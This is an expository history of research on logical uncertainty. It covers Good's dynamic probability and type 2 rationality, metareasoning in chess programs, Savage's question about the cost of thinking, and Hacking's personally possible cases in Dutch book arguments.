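# The history of research on logical uncertainty, from dynamic probability to logical induction

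## What logical uncertainty is and why probability theory leaves no room for it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow logically from what one already knows. A programmer may understand every line of a program without knowing what it will print, because running it would take a week, or longer than the age of the universe. The program determines the output, but she has not calculated it. Most people in her position would still put odds on the output, but standard probability theory rules such odds out. Since about 1950, statisticians, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have tried to build a theory that allows them.

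*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from ordinary, empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows which algorithm the computer runs but not what it will output. If a coin toss she did not see determined the input, her uncertainty is empirical. She cannot work out how the coin fell by thinking, so she has to look, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities after an observation, then gives her new odds. If she knows the input, and the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, her uncertainty is logical. She can find the answer by calculation alone, and her odds ought to change as she works, even though she observes nothing new.

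In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty occur together. A poker player does not know which cards her opponent holds, and she may not have worked out which hands those cards could make either. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, claims that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty.

People assign fairly definite probabilities to mathematical statements they have not proved. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) asks for the digit of pi in decimal place 10^100 and expects his readers to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is fixed and nobody has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often. For a large number N that one has not yet tested for divisors, he suggests a probability of about 1/ln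 N that N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a thousand-digit number, this probability is roughly 1 in 2,300, and one should double it on noticing that the last digit is odd. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they could not say by how much.

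### Sentences, proofs and programs

Most of the theories in this history attach probabilities to sentences, so describing them requires a few terms from mathematical logic. A formal language is a set of symbols with exact rules for which strings of them count as sentences. Axioms are the sentences accepted at the outset. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. The last sentence of a proof is a theorem. To refute a sentence is to prove its negation.

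Peano arithmetic is the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. The axioms suffice for any finite calculation, so every claim about a particular digit of pi has a proof or a refutation in Peano arithmetic, however long. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that, if everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, some other sentences are undecidable, meaning they can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. One of them is the sentence expressing that Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction.

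A function is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops with the right output. Many functions are not computable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

### The laws of coherence

Textbooks usually attach probabilities to events. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) gives the laws of probability for sentences instead. Here, P(A) means the probability of sentence A.

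1. Normalisation: P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth, and P(A) = 0 if A is a contradiction.
2. Monotonicity: if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
3. Additivity: if A and B exclude each other, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The whole difficulty depends on monotonicity, which, as Hosni and Landes point out, is redundant because it follows from additivity. Suppose that A implies B. Then B can be true either with A or without A, and these two cases exclude each other. By additivity, P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least P(A).

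A reasoner is coherent if its probabilities obey these laws. For a reasoner who is certain of some axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic, "implies" means "implies given the axioms". Yuan notes that a coherent reasoner then assigns probability 1 to every sentence provable from the axioms and 0 to every sentence refutable from them.

Let D be the sentence "the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7". If D is true, Peano arithmetic proves it. A provable sentence follows from any premise, so 1+1=2 implies D, and by monotonicity P(1+1=2) ≤ P(D). Since P(1+1=2) is 1, P(D) is also 1, so a coherent reasoner, in the example that Garrabrant and colleagues use, has to be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1+1=2. If D is false, Peano arithmetic proves its negation, which gets probability 1 by the same steps, so by additivity P(D) is 0. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore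 incoherent, including the sensible answer of 1/10. The reasoner can find out whether 0 or 1 is the coherent answer only by computing the digit.

LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on an online forum about reasoning, makes the argument in reverse. Suppose that the digit in place 10^100 is in fact even, and that someone gives "it is odd" a probability of one half. That sentence contradicts the axioms, and any statement follows from a contradiction, including "I will win a billion dollars". By monotonicity, every such statement must then have a probability of at least one half, which makes the prospect of winning the billion dollars worth at least $500 million.

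Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what she knows. As the derivation shows, coherence requires it. The assumption is often harmless. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the example of a statistician who has two hypotheses about the bias of a coin and will observe twenty tosses. She can survey all the possible results and easily see how they bear on the hypotheses, so assuming that she knows these relations causes no problem. The assumption matters when the consequences of a hypothesis are hard to trace. Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and someone who has not worked out what the hypothesis implies does not have that number.

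Weakening the law of normalisation would not fully solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists versions of differing strength, and the weakest requires certainty only about tautologies, the sentences that are true purely because of how they combine words like "and", "not" and "if". Under that version, a reasoner could treat sentences about pi as unrelated to the axioms and to one another, and give D whatever probability she liked. She would still have to be certain of every tautology, though, and some are hard to recognise. Pettigrew imagines a first-year student who has just learned to test a formula by writing out its truth table, with one row for each way of making its parts true or false. The teacher asks about Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), which is a tautology. Nobody would call the student irrational for being unsure before she starts,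 or for growing surer as each of the four rows comes out true. With 300 letters instead of two, the table would have about 10^90 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The problem is worse for arithmetic, because no program can be coherent over the whole language of Peano arithmetic. A coherent program would assign 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, so one could separate the two by checking whether its output was above or below one half. Logicians have proved that no program can separate them, even if it may give any answer on undecidable sentences. Coherence also allows a reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic to be uncertain only about undecidable sentences, such as whether arithmetic is consistent, and not about the 87,653rd digit of pi.

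### The Dutch book argument

The main obstacle to solving this problem by dropping the laws of probability is an argument that Frank Ramsey sketched in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti developed in 1937. It is meant to show that anyone who breaks the laws is irrational.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who gives the sentence probability p should be willing to buy or sell the ticket for p dollars. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the person's own odds, that together lose money whatever happens. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives an example. A person assigns probability 0.51 to a sentence and 0.51 to its negation. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each, for $1.02 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she gets back $1 and loses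 two cents. If her probabilities had summed to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her instead.

The general theorem is that a bookmaker can construct such a set of bets against any odds that violate the laws. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose odds obey the laws. The word "coherent" comes from de Finetti, who used it for degrees of belief that no bookmaker can exploit in this way.

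The argument is weak as a warning about money, because people can decline to bet, and a careless bookmaker might take the wrong side and give the incoherent bettor a sure gain. Ramsey and de Finetti both saw the sure loss as a sign of inconsistency, and that reading is persuasive in the example. The woman who pays $1.02 for a guaranteed dollar has put two prices on the same thing, and she can see this by adding up her own numbers.

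Now suppose that our bettor gives D, the claim that the digit of pi is a 7, a probability of 1/10. If the digit is a 7, the bookmaker buys a ticket on D from her for ten cents and collects a dollar, so she loses ninety cents. If it is some other digit, he sells her the ticket for ten cents and pays nothing. In each case a single bet makes the book, because she loses whatever happens in the world. The bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the bettor lacks, and she could not have detected the problem from her own probabilities.

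Whether she has done anything wrong depends on what "sure" means in "sure loss", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows. If a sure loss is one that the bettor could foresee given what she knows, she faces none, and the argument gives her no reason to change her odds. If it is a loss in every logically possible case, she faces one. Pettigrew makes the same point in terms of possible worlds. The argument compares how a person's bets turn out across a set of worlds. If that set contains only logically possible worlds, the digit has its true value in all of them, and the argument requires the person to be logically omniscient. The philosopher James Joyce's 1998 argument from accuracy has the same feature. Under it, a set of probabilities is irrational if some alternative is closer to the truth in every possible world. When D is true, a probability of 0.2 for D is closer to the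 truth than 0.1 in every logically possible world, and a probability of 1 is closest.

Taken at face value, the betting test also gives bad advice. Suppose that someone must quote odds on a sentence that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. If she quotes a figure between 0 and 1, an opponent who knows the answer can guarantee that she loses, whereas a blind guess of 0 or 1 might be right and avoid the loss. The encyclopedia entry, drawing on work by the philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara and others, notes that the intermediate figure may still be more rational, because it fits her evidence. That seems correct, and it is a serious objection to applying the classical test to people who have not finished their calculations. It is a much weaker objection to testing odds by bets in general, since one could restrict the bookmaker to bets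 that someone with limited ability to calculate could find.

### Which laws, and which numbers

A theory of logical uncertainty has to specify which laws a limited reasoner should obey, given that she cannot obey all the usual ones, and what number she should assign to a sentence before she has a proof or a refutation. These are different problems, and much of the research has made progress on only one of them.

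A natural answer is to suspend monotonicity until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 as proposing relaxations of this kind. Someone who has not yet computed the digit may then give D the sensible probability of 1/10, but the relaxed law equally permits silly values such as 0.9 or one in a million.

Frequencies supply a probability for D, since about a tenth of the known digits of pi are 7s. They help less with how the probabilities of related sentences should fit together. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program whose output on the input 7 nobody has computed. A reasoner who sees that the output cannot be both 0 and 1 should give those two claims probabilities that sum to at most 1, long before she can run the program. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that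 the institute's researchers had learned to handle relations among sentences and frequencies within a class of similar sentences separately, but found it difficult to handle both at once.

The field also had no agreed test of success. Garrabrant and colleagues note that, without one, researchers commonly listed properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have and then looked for conflicts among them.

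In a 1713 book, Jacob Bernoulli had already tried to measure how strongly a proof supports its conclusion. According to *The Force of Proof by Which any Argument Prevails* (2018), his modern readers disagree over whether to express his idea using expected values or probabilities that need not be additive. George Boole's *Laws of Thought* (1854) based logic and probability on a common calculus. Hosni and Landes trace to it the observation that partial information may fix only the limits between which a probability lies.

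The modern work starts with the British statistician I. J. Good, who recognised the conflict with omniscience in 1950, returned to it until 1977 and used a digit of pi as an example. In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage asked what guidance the theory could give a person for whom thinking takes effort, and Hacking replied. Philosophers of science came to the problem in the 1980s by asking how a scientist can learn that her theory implies a fact she already knew. Logicians, from Haim Gaifman in 1964 to Marcus Hutter and colleagues in 2013, meanwhile studied probabilities on the sentences of formal languages, mostly without limits on computation. Between 2012 and 2016 researchers at MIRI, who wanted a theory of reliable artificial reasoners, drew on both literatures and developed logical induction. Later work has extended that theory and produced several rivals.

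## Good's dynamic probability, 1950 to 1977

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War and then became a statistician. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) treated probabilities as personal judgments that must be consistent with each other under a few axioms. He pointed out that these axioms ruled out an ordinary judgment about the millionth digit of pi. Nobody had computed that digit, so it was natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to give a probability of about 1/10 to its being a 7, but his theorems required the probability to be 0 or 1.

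Good thought the difficulty extended beyond bets on digits. He noted that applied mathematicians and chess players often save time by taking a theorem to be true because it seems very likely. In one of his examples, someone computing a sequence that approaches a limit sees that the last three terms are close together, stops, and takes the latest term as near enough to the limit. The terms might still be moving slowly towards a limit some way off, but few people bother to try to prove that they are not.

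### The amended axiom

In the book's original system, axiom A4 makes equivalent propositions interchangeable. Good proposed replacing it with A4′, which applies only if "you have seen that E and F are equivalent". In that case P(E | H), the probability of E given H, equals P(F | H), and P(H | E) equals P(H | F). For implication, this means that P(E | H) is 1 when we have seen that H implies E, rather than whenever H implies E.

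If H implies E, then "H and E" is true exactly when H is true, so the two are equivalent. Someone who has seen this has to give them the same probability. By the multiplication law, P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E | H). Since the left side equals P(H), P(E | H) must be 1, unless P(H) is 0. Someone who has not seen the implication has no reason to equate P(H and E) with P(H), and may give P(E | H) another value. For example, if H contains the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic, and E says that a particular digit of pi is 7, that probability can be 1/10.

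The amendment also changes when beliefs count as unreasonable. Good called a body of beliefs reasonable if no contradiction emerges when one reasons from it. Under A4′, he wrote, someone who finds a contradiction should say that the beliefs are "now unreasonable", though they may have been reasonable the day before. He expected this to appeal to intuitionists, mathematicians who count a statement as true only once somebody can prove it. He did not rework his theorems under the new axiom, and said only that he thought the theory would develop in much the same way.

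A4′ can require a person to give two statements the same probability before she has noticed that they are equivalent. Suppose a student saw last year that E and F are equivalent, and saw this morning that F and G are, but has never thought about E and G together. The axiom gives P(E) = P(F) and P(F) = P(G), so P(E) = P(G) follows whether or not she has noticed. If a chain of a thousand such equivalences connected two statements, she would have to give both the same probability as soon as she had seen every link. The word "now" weakens this requirement somewhat, since her beliefs become unreasonable only when the contradiction comes to light. But the axiom doesn't specify how much of what she has seen she must put together.

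### Judgments in, inequalities out

Good defined a theory of probability as a fixed method for getting new comparisons between beliefs out of old ones. In later work he called this the "black box" theory. A person puts in judgments, such as that rain tomorrow is more likely than her roof collapsing. The box, which contains the axioms and ordinary logic, produces new comparisons, typically inequalities. The inputs need not be numbers, and in the 1950 book they can also be preferences between actions or direct judgments of how strong a piece of evidence is.

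Suppose someone enters two judgments into the box, that H is more likely than not and that E has a probability below 0.4. They seem compatible to her. A week later she sees that H implies E. The box now returns P(E) ≥ P(H) > 0.5, which contradicts her second judgment. She has to withdraw one of them, and the box doesn't determine which.

Probability therefore depends on time in a way that it does not in the classical theory. In Good's 1950 notation, a degree of belief already depended on E, on H and on a state of mind that varied with the person and "the moment of believing". He then dropped the state of mind from the formulas, on the condition that the judgments were made close together in time. The later theory includes time again, as an index, so P_t(E | H) is the probability at time t. This probability can change as the person thinks, even if E, H and all the observations stay the same.

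Good first named the idea "evolving probability", in a 1968 paper titled *Corroboration, Explanation, Evolving Probability, Simplicity, and a Sharpened Razor*. In 1974 Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Britain, preferred "dynamic probability", and Good used that name in the title of his fullest account, *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977). Michie had known the project from its beginnings. In the preface to the 1950 book, Good thanks him, Turing and the mathematician Max Newman for reading a first draft written in 1946. The *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography* (2003), a guide to Good's publications, lists A4′ as the axiom "for dynamic probability" and traces it to his publication number 13. *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* identifies that publication as the 1950 book.

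### Maxwell's equations and Pólya's conjectures

Good used the idea to answer an objection from the philosopher Joseph Agassi. Fresnel's laws, from the 1820s, give the share of light that a surface such as glass reflects. Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, from the 1860s, imply these laws. By monotonicity, a theory cannot be more probable than anything it implies, so Maxwell's equations cannot be more probable than Fresnel's laws. Yet a physicist might trust the equations more, because evidence from all of electricity and magnetism supports them. Probability therefore seems to be a poor measure of trust in a theory.

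Monotonicity applies only once the physicist has seen that Maxwell's equations imply Fresnel's laws. Before that, she may reasonably give the equations a probability of 0.8 and the laws 0.6. When she follows the derivation, she has to revise these probabilities. This explains how a sensible person could have held the ranking that Agassi's argument forbids, but Agassi's inequality still applies to a physicist who knows the derivation.

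The amended axiom, A4′, does not settle how she should revise her probabilities. It permits both of the following results, among others. If she had treated the two theories as independent, she gave a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the case in which Maxwell is right and Fresnel wrong, which she now knows to be impossible. Ruling out that case and scaling the remaining 0.68 up to 1 raises Fresnel's laws from 0.6 to about 0.88 and lowers Maxwell's equations from 0.8 to about 0.71. If she had instead thought that Fresnel's laws could be true only if Maxwell's equations were, the same procedure puts both at 0.75.

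George Pólya worked on a neighbouring problem in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), which describes how mathematicians come to believe conjectures that they cannot yet prove. If a conjecture A implies a consequence B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible, and the gain is larger the less likely B seemed beforehand. Bayes' theorem gives the same pattern. Since A implies B, P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B), so confirming a consequence that had a probability of 1/2 doubles the probability of the conjecture.

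Pólya relied on the direction of such changes and declined to put definite numbers on the credibility of a conjecture. Good was willing to use numbers, or at least upper and lower limits. Pólya's argument works only if P(B) is below 1 before the case is checked, which Good's amended axiom allows by making probability dynamic. If B is a provable fact of arithmetic, the classical theory gives it a probability of 1 from the start, and dividing by 1 leaves the probability of the conjecture unchanged.

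### How much a calculation tells

In information theory, learning that E is true provides −log P(E) of information, so the less probable E was, the more information this is. Under the classical laws of probability, every theorem has probability 1, so by this measure someone who spends a year proving a theorem learns nothing. Good proposed using the theorem's dynamic probability just before the proof instead.

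For the digit of pi, that probability is 1/10. With logarithms to base 2, finding that the digit is a 7 yields about 3.3 bits. The measure adds up over the stages of a calculation. If a shortcut first revealed that the digit was odd, that would yield 1 bit, and finding the 7 among the five odd digits would yield the other 2.3. Finding only that the digit is not a 7, which had a probability of 0.9, yields about 0.15 bits.

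These figures depend on who is calculating and when. A reader who already knows the proof gets 0 bits from seeing it again. The figures also don't measure whether the result is useful to her, which depends on what she will do with it.

### Type 2 rationality

Good wrote in 1950 that it is rational to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This rule, which he later called type 1 rationality, takes the probabilities as given and ignores the effort of arriving at them. Type 2 rationality means maximising expected utility while taking the effort of thinking into account.

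Suppose a ticket costs $15 and pays $100 if an uncomputed digit of pi is a 7. At a probability of 0.1, the ticket is worth $10 on average, so a buyer would lose $5 on average and should decline. Now suppose she can compute the digit before deciding. With a probability of 0.1 she will find a 7, buy the ticket and gain $85. Otherwise she will keep her money. The calculation is worth 0.1 × $85 = $8.50 to her, so she should do it only if she values the time, electricity and trouble it takes at less than that.

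The value of calculating depends on the decision. If the same ticket cost $5, she would buy it without calculating and expect to gain $5. Calculating first would raise her expected gain to 0.1 × 95 = $9.50, so the calculation would be worth only $4.50. The calculation would be worth the most, $9, if the ticket cost exactly $10, the price at which she has no reason to prefer buying to declining.

A calculation can be informative and still be worthless. Suppose a shortcut for the $15 ticket reveals only whether the digit is one of 0 and 1. If it is, she declines the ticket. If it isn't, the probability of a 7 rises to 1/8 and the ticket is worth $12.50, so she still declines. She learns something about the digit, but her decision is the same either way, so she should pay nothing for the shortcut.

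The arithmetic is the same as for buying evidence. In 1967 Good had published a proof that free evidence never lowers a person's expected utility if she uses it rationally. Frank Ramsey had given a similar argument in an unpublished note, as had the philosopher Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper. In the ticket example, a calculation takes the place of the observation. The classical laws rule out this substitution, because a reasoner who follows them already gives the digit its true probability of 0 or 1 and would never pay to compute it.

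Good also used type 2 rationality to defend rough statistical methods. By this standard, a statistician acts rationally when she skips a full analysis because it would take more effort than it could be worth, even if her shortcuts are not entirely consistent with one another.

### Chess

Chess suited Good's purposes because both players see the whole board, and the rules and the position together settle whether White can force a win. A player can be unsure only because she has not worked it out. Good used the term "surface probability" for the probability she would give to a win from the visible features of a position, before analysing any lines of play. Analysis then changes this probability without adding any new fact about the board.

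The usual way of scoring material fits this picture. Players count a pawn as 1, a bishop as a little over 3 and a queen as about 9, and take the difference between the two sides' totals. In the 1950 book, Good had used the logarithm of the odds to measure the weight of evidence, and logarithms add when the odds multiply. A piece's value can therefore be read as a weight of evidence for winning. If an extra pawn triples the odds, a bishop worth three and a quarter pawns multiplies them by 3^3.25, or about 35. From a level position, an extra pawn then gives a 75% chance of winning and an extra bishop about 97%.

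This treats each chess piece as separate evidence, which is only roughly true. Two bishops are usually worth more than twice as much as one, since each covers the squares the other cannot reach, and the *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography* lists three of Good's publications under the advantage of the bishop pair. At the extreme, an extra queen would multiply the odds by nearly 20,000, which should not be taken literally.

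Type 2 rationality gives the player a rule for when to stop analysing. Suppose that move A has a surface probability of winning of 0.60 and move B one of 0.55. She thinks that analysing B has a one in five chance of uncovering a strong attack. Finding it would raise B's probability to 0.95, and not finding it would lower it to 0.45. The weighted average of these results is 0.55, as it should be, since that is B's current probability. If she finds the attack, she switches from A to B and gains 0.35. The analysis is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, and she should do it unless using the time would reduce her chance of winning by more than seven percentage points. If further analysis of A could only move its probability to 0.58 or 0.62, it is worth nothing, because she would play A in both cases.

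A player cannot do this calculation for every position, so she needs some sign that analysis is likely to change her mind. Chess programmers call a position quiescent when no captures or threats are pending, and in such a position the surface probability is fairly reliable. The index lists "quiescence, turbulence, and agitation" among its entries for Good's work on chess.

### Computation as an action with a cost

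Computer scientists developed this line of thought in the 1980s. In a 1987 paper on reasoning with limited computational resources, Eric Horvitz separated the value of a program's answer from the harm caused by the delay in reaching it. Medicine was one of his main applications. If a program spends another ten minutes refining its diagnosis, it may recommend a better treatment, but the patient may get worse in the meantime. The program should keep computing only while the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the expected harm from waiting.

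Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this into a general scheme in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action that takes time and may change which move the program makes in the world. Its net value is the expected utility of computing and then acting, minus the expected utility of acting at once. The program repeatedly runs the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, and then it acts. Russell later credited Good with the underlying principle.

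Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and a program that did it perfectly would have no time left for anything else. Russell and Wefald therefore used a quicker approximation, in which the program values each step as if it were the last one before acting. This can fail, as it does with the $15 ticket. One shortcut tests whether the digit is a 0 or a 1, another tests whether it is a 2 or a 3, and neither is worth anything by itself. If both tests are negative, however, the probability of a 7 rises to 1/6, and buying the ticket gains $1.67 on average. This happens six times in ten, so the two shortcuts together are worth $1, but a program that looks only one step ahead would run neither.

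Chess offers a practical test of whether it is worthwhile to choose one's computations. The standard method was to search every line to a fixed depth, using a technique called alpha-beta to skip lines that could not affect the result. Berliner and McConnell (1994), in *B\* Probability Based Search*, complained that such a search could examine millions of positions, over 99% of which no good player would consider. Their program gives each move a realistic value and an optimistic one, and it stops when one move's realistic value is at least as good as the optimistic value of every other move. In one of their examples, a pawn can capture a queen and every other move loses. The program examines a single position and plays the capture without working out whether it wins or only draws.

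Such a clean separation is rare, so in practice the program stops when a better alternative is unlikely enough. To judge this, it uses a probability distribution over a move's possible values instead of two limits, an idea that Berliner and McConnell took from an earlier thesis by Andrew Palay. A distribution also includes information that two limits leave out. Two moves may each have a value between 0 and 99, but if one leads to three promising continuations and the other to only one, the first is the better choice because it can still turn out well if two of its continuations fail.

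In their tests, the program did better than any purely selective searcher reported before, and they expected it to gain more from faster hardware than exhaustive search would. They had built the chess machine Hitech to run this kind of search, but it played so well with ordinary alpha-beta that they put the selective method aside for years. Thinking about what to compute helps when computations are slow, but a machine that can examine a position almost instantly may do better to examine it than to consider whether it should.

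### Where the first number comes from

All of these calculations start from a supplied probability. In the ticket example it was 0.1, but A4′, like other relaxations of monotonicity, also permits 0.9. A buyer who starts from 0.9 values the $15 ticket at $90 and is ready to buy it at once. She expects that computing the digit first would raise her expected gain from $75 to 0.9 × 85 = $76.50, so she would pay at most $1.50 for the calculation. If she treats many digits this way, and about a tenth of them are 7s, she will lose an average of $5 per ticket. Type 2 rationality doesn't prevent these losses, because the value of thinking is calculated from the same bad probability.

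A user of the black box can get a probability of 1/10 by entering the judgment that the ten digits are equally likely, but nothing requires her to make that judgment. The amended axiom specifies when a probability may change, but not what it should be before she has seen the implication. Chess programmers can partly fill this gap with statistics from thousands of similar positions in earlier games, but a mathematician with a single unproved conjecture has no obvious class of similar cases to consult.

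Good did not regard this as a defect for human users. He doubted that anyone could construct a generally applicable objective theory, and said that his own "leaves a little freedom of choice to the individual". But he wrote in 1950 that an electronic reasoning machine, if anyone ever built one, would need something like the system the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was then developing. In Carnap's system, the structure of a language fixes the probabilities of its sentences, with no personal judgment as input.

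## Savage's question about the cost of thinking, and Hacking's answer

Good had changed an axiom so that a person could be unsure about a digit of pi, but he had not explained how she could escape the Dutch book argument. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking gave an explanation in 1967, in answer to a question from the American statistician L. J. Savage. He proposed testing a person's odds against the cases she has not yet ruled out, including some that are logically impossible.

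### Savage's question

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts from a person's preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy certain postulates, she chooses as if she assigned probabilities to the states and maximised expected utility.

Savage's theory implies omniscience even without its postulates, because it treats acts with the same consequences in every state as the same act. Suppose that some remote digit of pi is a 7. A ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 then pays $1 in every state, so it is the same act as a gift of $1, and a person cannot prefer the gift to the ticket. Savage accepted the consequence that a person who meets his standard cannot be uncertain about any mathematical statement that has a proof or a refutation. For this reason he doubted that Pólya's work on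 conjectures could lead to a truly formal theory of their probability.

Savage returned to the problem in a talk to philosophers, *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), in which he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking, or whether that would entail paradox. He suspected that it would but could not prove it.

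Adding computing to the list of acts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the person wins $100 for naming the digit correctly, and computing it costs $20. She can name one of the ten digits at once or compute first. If the digit is a 7, then in every state she gets $100 by naming 7 at once and $80 by computing first. The theory therefore ranks naming 7 above computing, however little computing costs. She can't follow this ranking, because she doesn't know that the digit is a 7. If she gives each digit a probability of 1/10, she expects $10 from guessing and $80 from computing, so she should compute. Representing her reasoning requires states in which the digit is something other than 7.

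### Possibility relative to a person

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) in effect supplied such states. The Dutch book argument requires omniscience because it counts a loss as sure if it occurs in every logically possible case. Pettigrew explains that textbooks use exactly these cases because the argument would not yield the usual laws with more of them, and its converse would fail with fewer. This choice makes both the Dutch book theorem and its converse true, but using it as a standard for judging people needs a separate justification.

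Pettigrew argues against it by starting from a standard that nobody accepts. If only the actual case counted, a person would be irrational whenever another choice would have turned out better, and anyone who carried an umbrella on a dry day would be at fault. A looser standard would count every case that contradicts no necessary truth. But Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, and on the usual philosophical view, that identity is necessary. Someone who has never learned of it has no grounds for excluding a case in which Carmichael was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker and Ture was not. Pettigrew thinks logical truths should be treated the same way. Someone who hasn't worked through Euclid's proof may not have excluded a case in which the axioms of arithmetic are true and there are only finitely many primes.

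For Hacking, a case is personally possible for someone if it could be actual as far as she knows. Pettigrew counts a case as possible until the person has ruled it out by observation, reasoning or some other process, since he prefers not to define the idea in terms of knowledge. On both definitions, her odds are irrational only if some set of bets at those odds loses in every case that is personally possible for her.

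This standard is weaker than the classical one because people do not automatically know what follows from what they know. Hacking pointed out that someone may know two premises and the rule that leads from them to a conclusion without ever having drawn that conclusion.

Suppose Ruth knows that a number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and she has just found that the digits of 8,751 add up to 21. Before she connects the two facts, someone asks for her odds that 8,751 is divisible by 3, and she answers 1/3, since a third of whole numbers are. A bookmaker then pays her 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if 8,751 is divisible by 3. She loses 67 cents if it is and gains 33 cents if it isn't. The second case is logically impossible, but she hasn't ruled it out, so by Hacking's standard she does not face a sure loss. Once she applies the rule to 8,751, only the first case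 is still possible for her. Selling the ticket for 33 cents would then be a sure loss, and her odds would be irrational if she kept them.

### The revised laws

Dogramaci (2018) summarises Hacking's version of the laws in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*. Under this version, a person is required to give a logical truth probability 1 only if she knows it is a logical truth, and to obey additivity for two sentences only if she knows they exclude each other.

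The classical laws gradually apply again as she learns more. Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". Taken as unrelated sentences, they can be true or false in eight combinations. De Finetti proved that probabilities are safe from a Dutch book exactly when each possible case can be given a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the probability of each sentence is the total weight of the cases in which it is true. Any bets at those odds have a weighted average result of zero, so they cannot lose in every case.

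If the person gives A a probability of 0.3 and B one of 0.4, the theorem puts these limits on C:

| What she has worked out | Cases left | Permitted probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | From 0.4 to 0.7 |
| A and B also exclude each other | 3 | Exactly 0.7 |

At the first stage she may even give C a probability of 0.2, less than she gives to either A or B.

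Hacking's approach does not clearly avoid the problem that Good's amended axiom had with chains of equivalences. Suppose a person rules out every case in which E and F differ, and later rules out every case in which F and G differ. She must then give E and G the same probability, even if she has never compared them.

Pettigrew considers a general form of this worry, that the theory replaces omniscience about logic with omniscience about one's own possibilities. He answers that a sentence is true in every personally possible case only if the person has ruled out every case in which it is false, and that she cannot do this without realising it. The two days of reasoning seem to be a counterexample. Each day's work rules out some of the cases in which E and G differ, and she might not notice that none are left. One could reply that she has not ruled out those cases until she combines the two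 results, but the theory would then need an account of which results a person has combined.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

Hacking also separated two ideas that textbooks often ran together. The first concerns the odds a person offers at a single moment on H, on E, and on H given E, where the last bet is called off if E is false. A bookmaker can exploit her unless her conditional probability P(H | E) equals P(H and E) divided by P(E). The second idea, which Hacking called the dynamic assumption, is that when she learns E, her new probability for H should be her old P(H | E). The ordinary Dutch book argument does not support this assumption, because that argument concerns bets she would accept all at once, and she states her new odds later.

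This matters for Savage's question because a person who computes a digit of pi changes her odds without observing anything. On Hacking's account, she can be coherent both in the morning, when she gives "the digit is a 7" a probability of 1/10, and at noon, when she has finished the computation and gives it a probability of 1. The weakened laws apply at each time separately and do not specify how she should change her odds in between.

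Not everyone who called himself a Bayesian accepted the dynamic assumption. Jeffrey remarked in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that he did not count as one under the definition in Hacking's paper. The philosopher David Lewis later gave a Dutch book argument for the assumption. If a person plans to respond to evidence in a way that violates the assumption, someone who knows her plan can offer her some bets now and others later that together lose her money whatever happens.

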